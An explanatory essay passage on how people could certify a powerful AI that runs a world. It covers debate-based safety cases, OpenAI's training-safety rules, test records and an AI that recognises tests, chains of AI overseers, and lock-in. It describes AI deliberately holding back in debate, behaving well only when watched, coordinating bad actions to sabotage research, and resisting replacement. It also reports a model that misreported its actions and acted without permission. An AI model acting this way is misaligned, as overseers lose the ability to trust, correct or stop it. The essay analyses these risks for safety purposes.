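3. The share of mistakes stays small while the AI is at work.
4. That many mistakes can't cause a disaster.

The developers can see when more training stops improving the AI's debating. But the AI might have stopped improving because it is deliberately holding back, so they also need evidence that it has no better strategy. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get this evidence and call it a major gap. To recognise a winning argument that the AI never made, somebody would probably have to be at least as good at debating as the AI, or be able to read what it knows. *This premise needs a stronger checker.*

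The claim that good debating leads to correct answers is hard to test because nobody has a set of known correct answers to check against. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every argument and counterargument and asks for a human judgment at the end of each line of argument. The developers need a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process. They also need evidence that the process gives true answers and would still do so if it were slightly different.

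Random human mistakes should average out during training, but biases the judges share won't. People can test judges on mathematics problems with known answers, but the results may not carry over to other questions. An AI would also stand in for the human judges most of the time. Buhl and colleagues suggest showing that this AI isn't capable of secretly misrepresenting the judges, but they aren't sure the argument would work for a very capable AI. This premise needs a stronger checker too, to find biases that everybody shares and to confirm that the AI judge is faithful to the human ones.

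The developers keep debating the AI's answers and retraining it so that mistakes stay rare while it works. This helps only if they can tolerate some mistakes before correcting them.

To show that the remaining mistakes can't cause a disaster, the developers estimate how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in each run between resets, 1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage takes 30. If the bad actions are independent, the chance of at least 30 in one run is about one in 5 million. But an average of 1% over 100 runs allows 1,000 bad actions, and an AI that could coordinate between runs might commit them all in one. The estimate of 30 may also need a stronger checker than people, who might miss a way to sabotage the research in three actions.

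The argument works only when the stakes are low. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, and *k* the number of decisions the AI makes before its developers retrain it. The stakes are low if ρ*k* is small compared with everything that could be lost. If each decision can destroy at most a millionth of the total and the developers retrain the AI after every 100 decisions, they can lose at most 0.01% before correcting it. If one decision can destroy everything, the stakes are high no matter how often they retrain it.

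An AI builder that makes one decision for each of ten billion people and gets one in a million wrong makes 10,000 wrong decisions. It also has to make value judgments, which Buhl and colleagues leave out of their sketch. They don't think anybody can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques, though they hope to improve it. For higher stakes, one of their ideas is to check possible actions before the AI carries any out. This seems sensible, but they acknowledge it wouldn't completely solve the problem.

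*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI researchers for tending to use safety cases to justify finished systems, whereas established industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. If the builder presented a safety case only after finishing its world, the checkers could no longer use it to improve the design.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026 OpenAI applied the idea to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends that developers of the most advanced models write structured safety documentation before continuing any such training. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI acknowledges that making these cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each level of AI capability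 brings new complexity.

The documentation should cover how developers train a model to behave well, contain it, and monitor it. The Chinese journalist 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review that follows. Somebody other than the author writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training. If a new problem might undermine the case, OpenAI plans to pause all the affected training.

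These rules should help to catch careless work and wishful thinking, but the people with a veto can use it only against problems they or their tools can recognise. The guidelines also cover only this stage of training, not how people later use the model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it cuts its most advanced models off from the live internet during training. As a model moves from training to use by employees and then by the public, it gains more access, and its good behaviour matters more. A builder running a world would have far more access than any of these models.

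OpenAI has also agreed to let outside assessors examine its models. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, according to plans quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will assess whether training has rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind it. If people couldn't detect that reasoning, finding no attempts at subversion would be much less reassuring.

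Confidence in an AI may become harder to justify as AI improves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. OpenAI proposes requiring developers to show that they can still monitor their models before going beyond a first capability threshold.

### What a good record shows

If an AI has been observed only while people could correct it, the people checking its work can't tell from its good behavior what it would do if they couldn't. Similarly, a shop owner who has counted a cashier's till every evening for ten years and never found money missing knows that the cashier can count, but not what she would do if the owner stopped checking.

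Let *t* be the chance that an AI is trustworthy before any tests, and *r* the chance that an untrustworthy AI would pass all of them. If a trustworthy AI always passes, the chance that an AI with a perfect record is trustworthy is

$$\frac{t}{t+(1-t)r}.$$

The table shows what the checkers learn from 1,000 passed tests if they start at 50%.

| What an untrustworthy AI would do | Chance it passes all 1,000 tests | Chance that an AI with this record is trustworthy |
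|---|---:|---:|
| Misbehave in 1% of tests | 0.00004 | 99.996% |
| Recognise 99% of tests and misbehave in 10% of the others | 0.37 | 73% |
| Recognise every test and behave well | 1 | 50% |

A good record is strong evidence against ordinary faults, but weak evidence against the possibility that an AI behaves well only when it thinks people are watching. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested and setting limits that would block further work, according to The Indian Express.

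An AI could also behave differently later without intending to deceive anyone. OpenAI notes that AIs can fail to apply the values they learned in training to unfamiliar situations. Running a world would probably be unlike anything in the AI's training. OpenAI also notes that future AIs need to hold human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them.

Developers could test an AI more thoroughly than anyone can test a surgeon or a cashier. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) points out that they could put it in many simulated situations, including ones where the stakes seem very high. The same AI might go through 3 million simulations, far more than the number of operations any surgeon could perform. This could justify more trust than anyone can reasonably place in a person, as long as the AI can't tell the simulations from reality. That condition is much harder to meet if people have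 to build simulations that fool a superintelligence. A test also can't fully recreate a situation in which people have lost the power to stop the AI, because they can still stop the test.

### Ten links in a chain

People might be able to certify the builder indirectly, by certifying a weaker AI and working up through a chain of overseers like those Engels and colleagues studied. Buhl and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which early AIs working under careful conditions do the research that makes later ones safe.

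AIs have already begun to check other AIs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses automated investigators to examine suspicious activity by its AIs. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company also expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

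The difficulty is that every link has to hold. If each of ten links holds with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that they all hold is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60.$$

If ten links each hold 95% of the time, the chance that all of them hold is 50% if no two ever fail together and 95% if they always fail together. For ten independent links to give a 99% chance overall, each would have to hold 99.9% of the time.

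Later AIs in the chain are much more likely to be trustworthy if people can correct a failure. Suppose a trustworthy AI has a 5% chance of leading to an untrustworthy successor, and after an untrustworthy AI, people have a 50% chance of noticing the problem and making the next one trustworthy. The tenth AI then has about a 91% chance of being trustworthy. But this assumes that people can still notice the problem as the AIs get stronger, and that the untrustworthy AI lets them replace it.

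*AGI and Lock-in* describes another way to stop errors from accumulating. An institution run by AIs could keep the original AI and run fresh copies of it to judge difficult decisions or check whether later AIs' values have changed. Copies that had learned about the situation in different ways could also vote, which would reduce random errors. But every copy would share any fault that people had missed in the original.

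A newer AI can also be less trustworthy than the one before it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. The newer model was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI found these problems in its own tests and cancelled the model's release, so the check worked in this case.

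Another option is to stop the chain before it reaches an AI that people can't control. OpenAI proposes limiting how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, because even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people understood too little of it. The limits could rise as people became more capable and more confident in their safety methods. People might then have to wait a long time for an AI that could build a good world, but they would have a better chance of understanding its work.

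### Keeping mistakes reversible

People need less confidence before taking a step they can undo. If wrongly accepting a world is a million times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the checkers can tolerate only a one-in-a-million chance that the world is bad. But if the builder first runs a single city, and people can take back control of it, accepting a bad builder might be only 99 times as bad as rejecting a good one. The checkers could then tolerate a 1% chance that the builder is bad. They would also see from the trial how people live under the builder.

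Even this trial isn't fully reversible, because taking back control won't revive anyone who died during it. A ten-year trial in one city also won't reveal a problem that takes eighty years to appear. An AI that expects people to end the trial if they dislike the results has a reason to behave well until they stop checking.

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid irreversible steps at the start. If an AI begins by acting on humanity's shared wishes, people can later choose to let everyone follow their own. But if it begins by acting on each person's separate wishes, nobody can change the rules for everyone, so any mistake in those rules will be permanent. He also wanted a young AI to suspend its work or call a programmer, rather than guess, when it was too unsure of people's wishes.

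*Lock-in* happens when an important feature of the long-term future goes from uncertain to largely settled. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI as capable as people could make it possible to preserve almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. AIs could store exact copies of those values in many places and correct any errors. If the institution that did this also dominated the world economically and militarily, it could prevent rivals from becoming strong enough to replace it. The paper does not predict that people would choose to do this.

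Lock-in could protect democracy as well as tyranny, and it would be excellent evidence that a good world will stay good. But if we were wrong that the world is good, lock-in would make that mistake permanent. Yudkowsky thought people might eventually choose to make some rights permanent, but he refused to write those rights into the AI himself. He expected that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. If each right has a 70% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are correct is less than 3%.

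The checkers would therefore want to keep their ability to change course for as long as they can. That requires knowing which decisions are reversible, and the builder may be the only one that can tell them. For example, they might agree to close the last power station that people can run without the builder, expecting to reopen it if anything goes wrong. If nobody remembers how to run it twenty years later, they will have lost their ability to turn the builder off without having decided to give it up.
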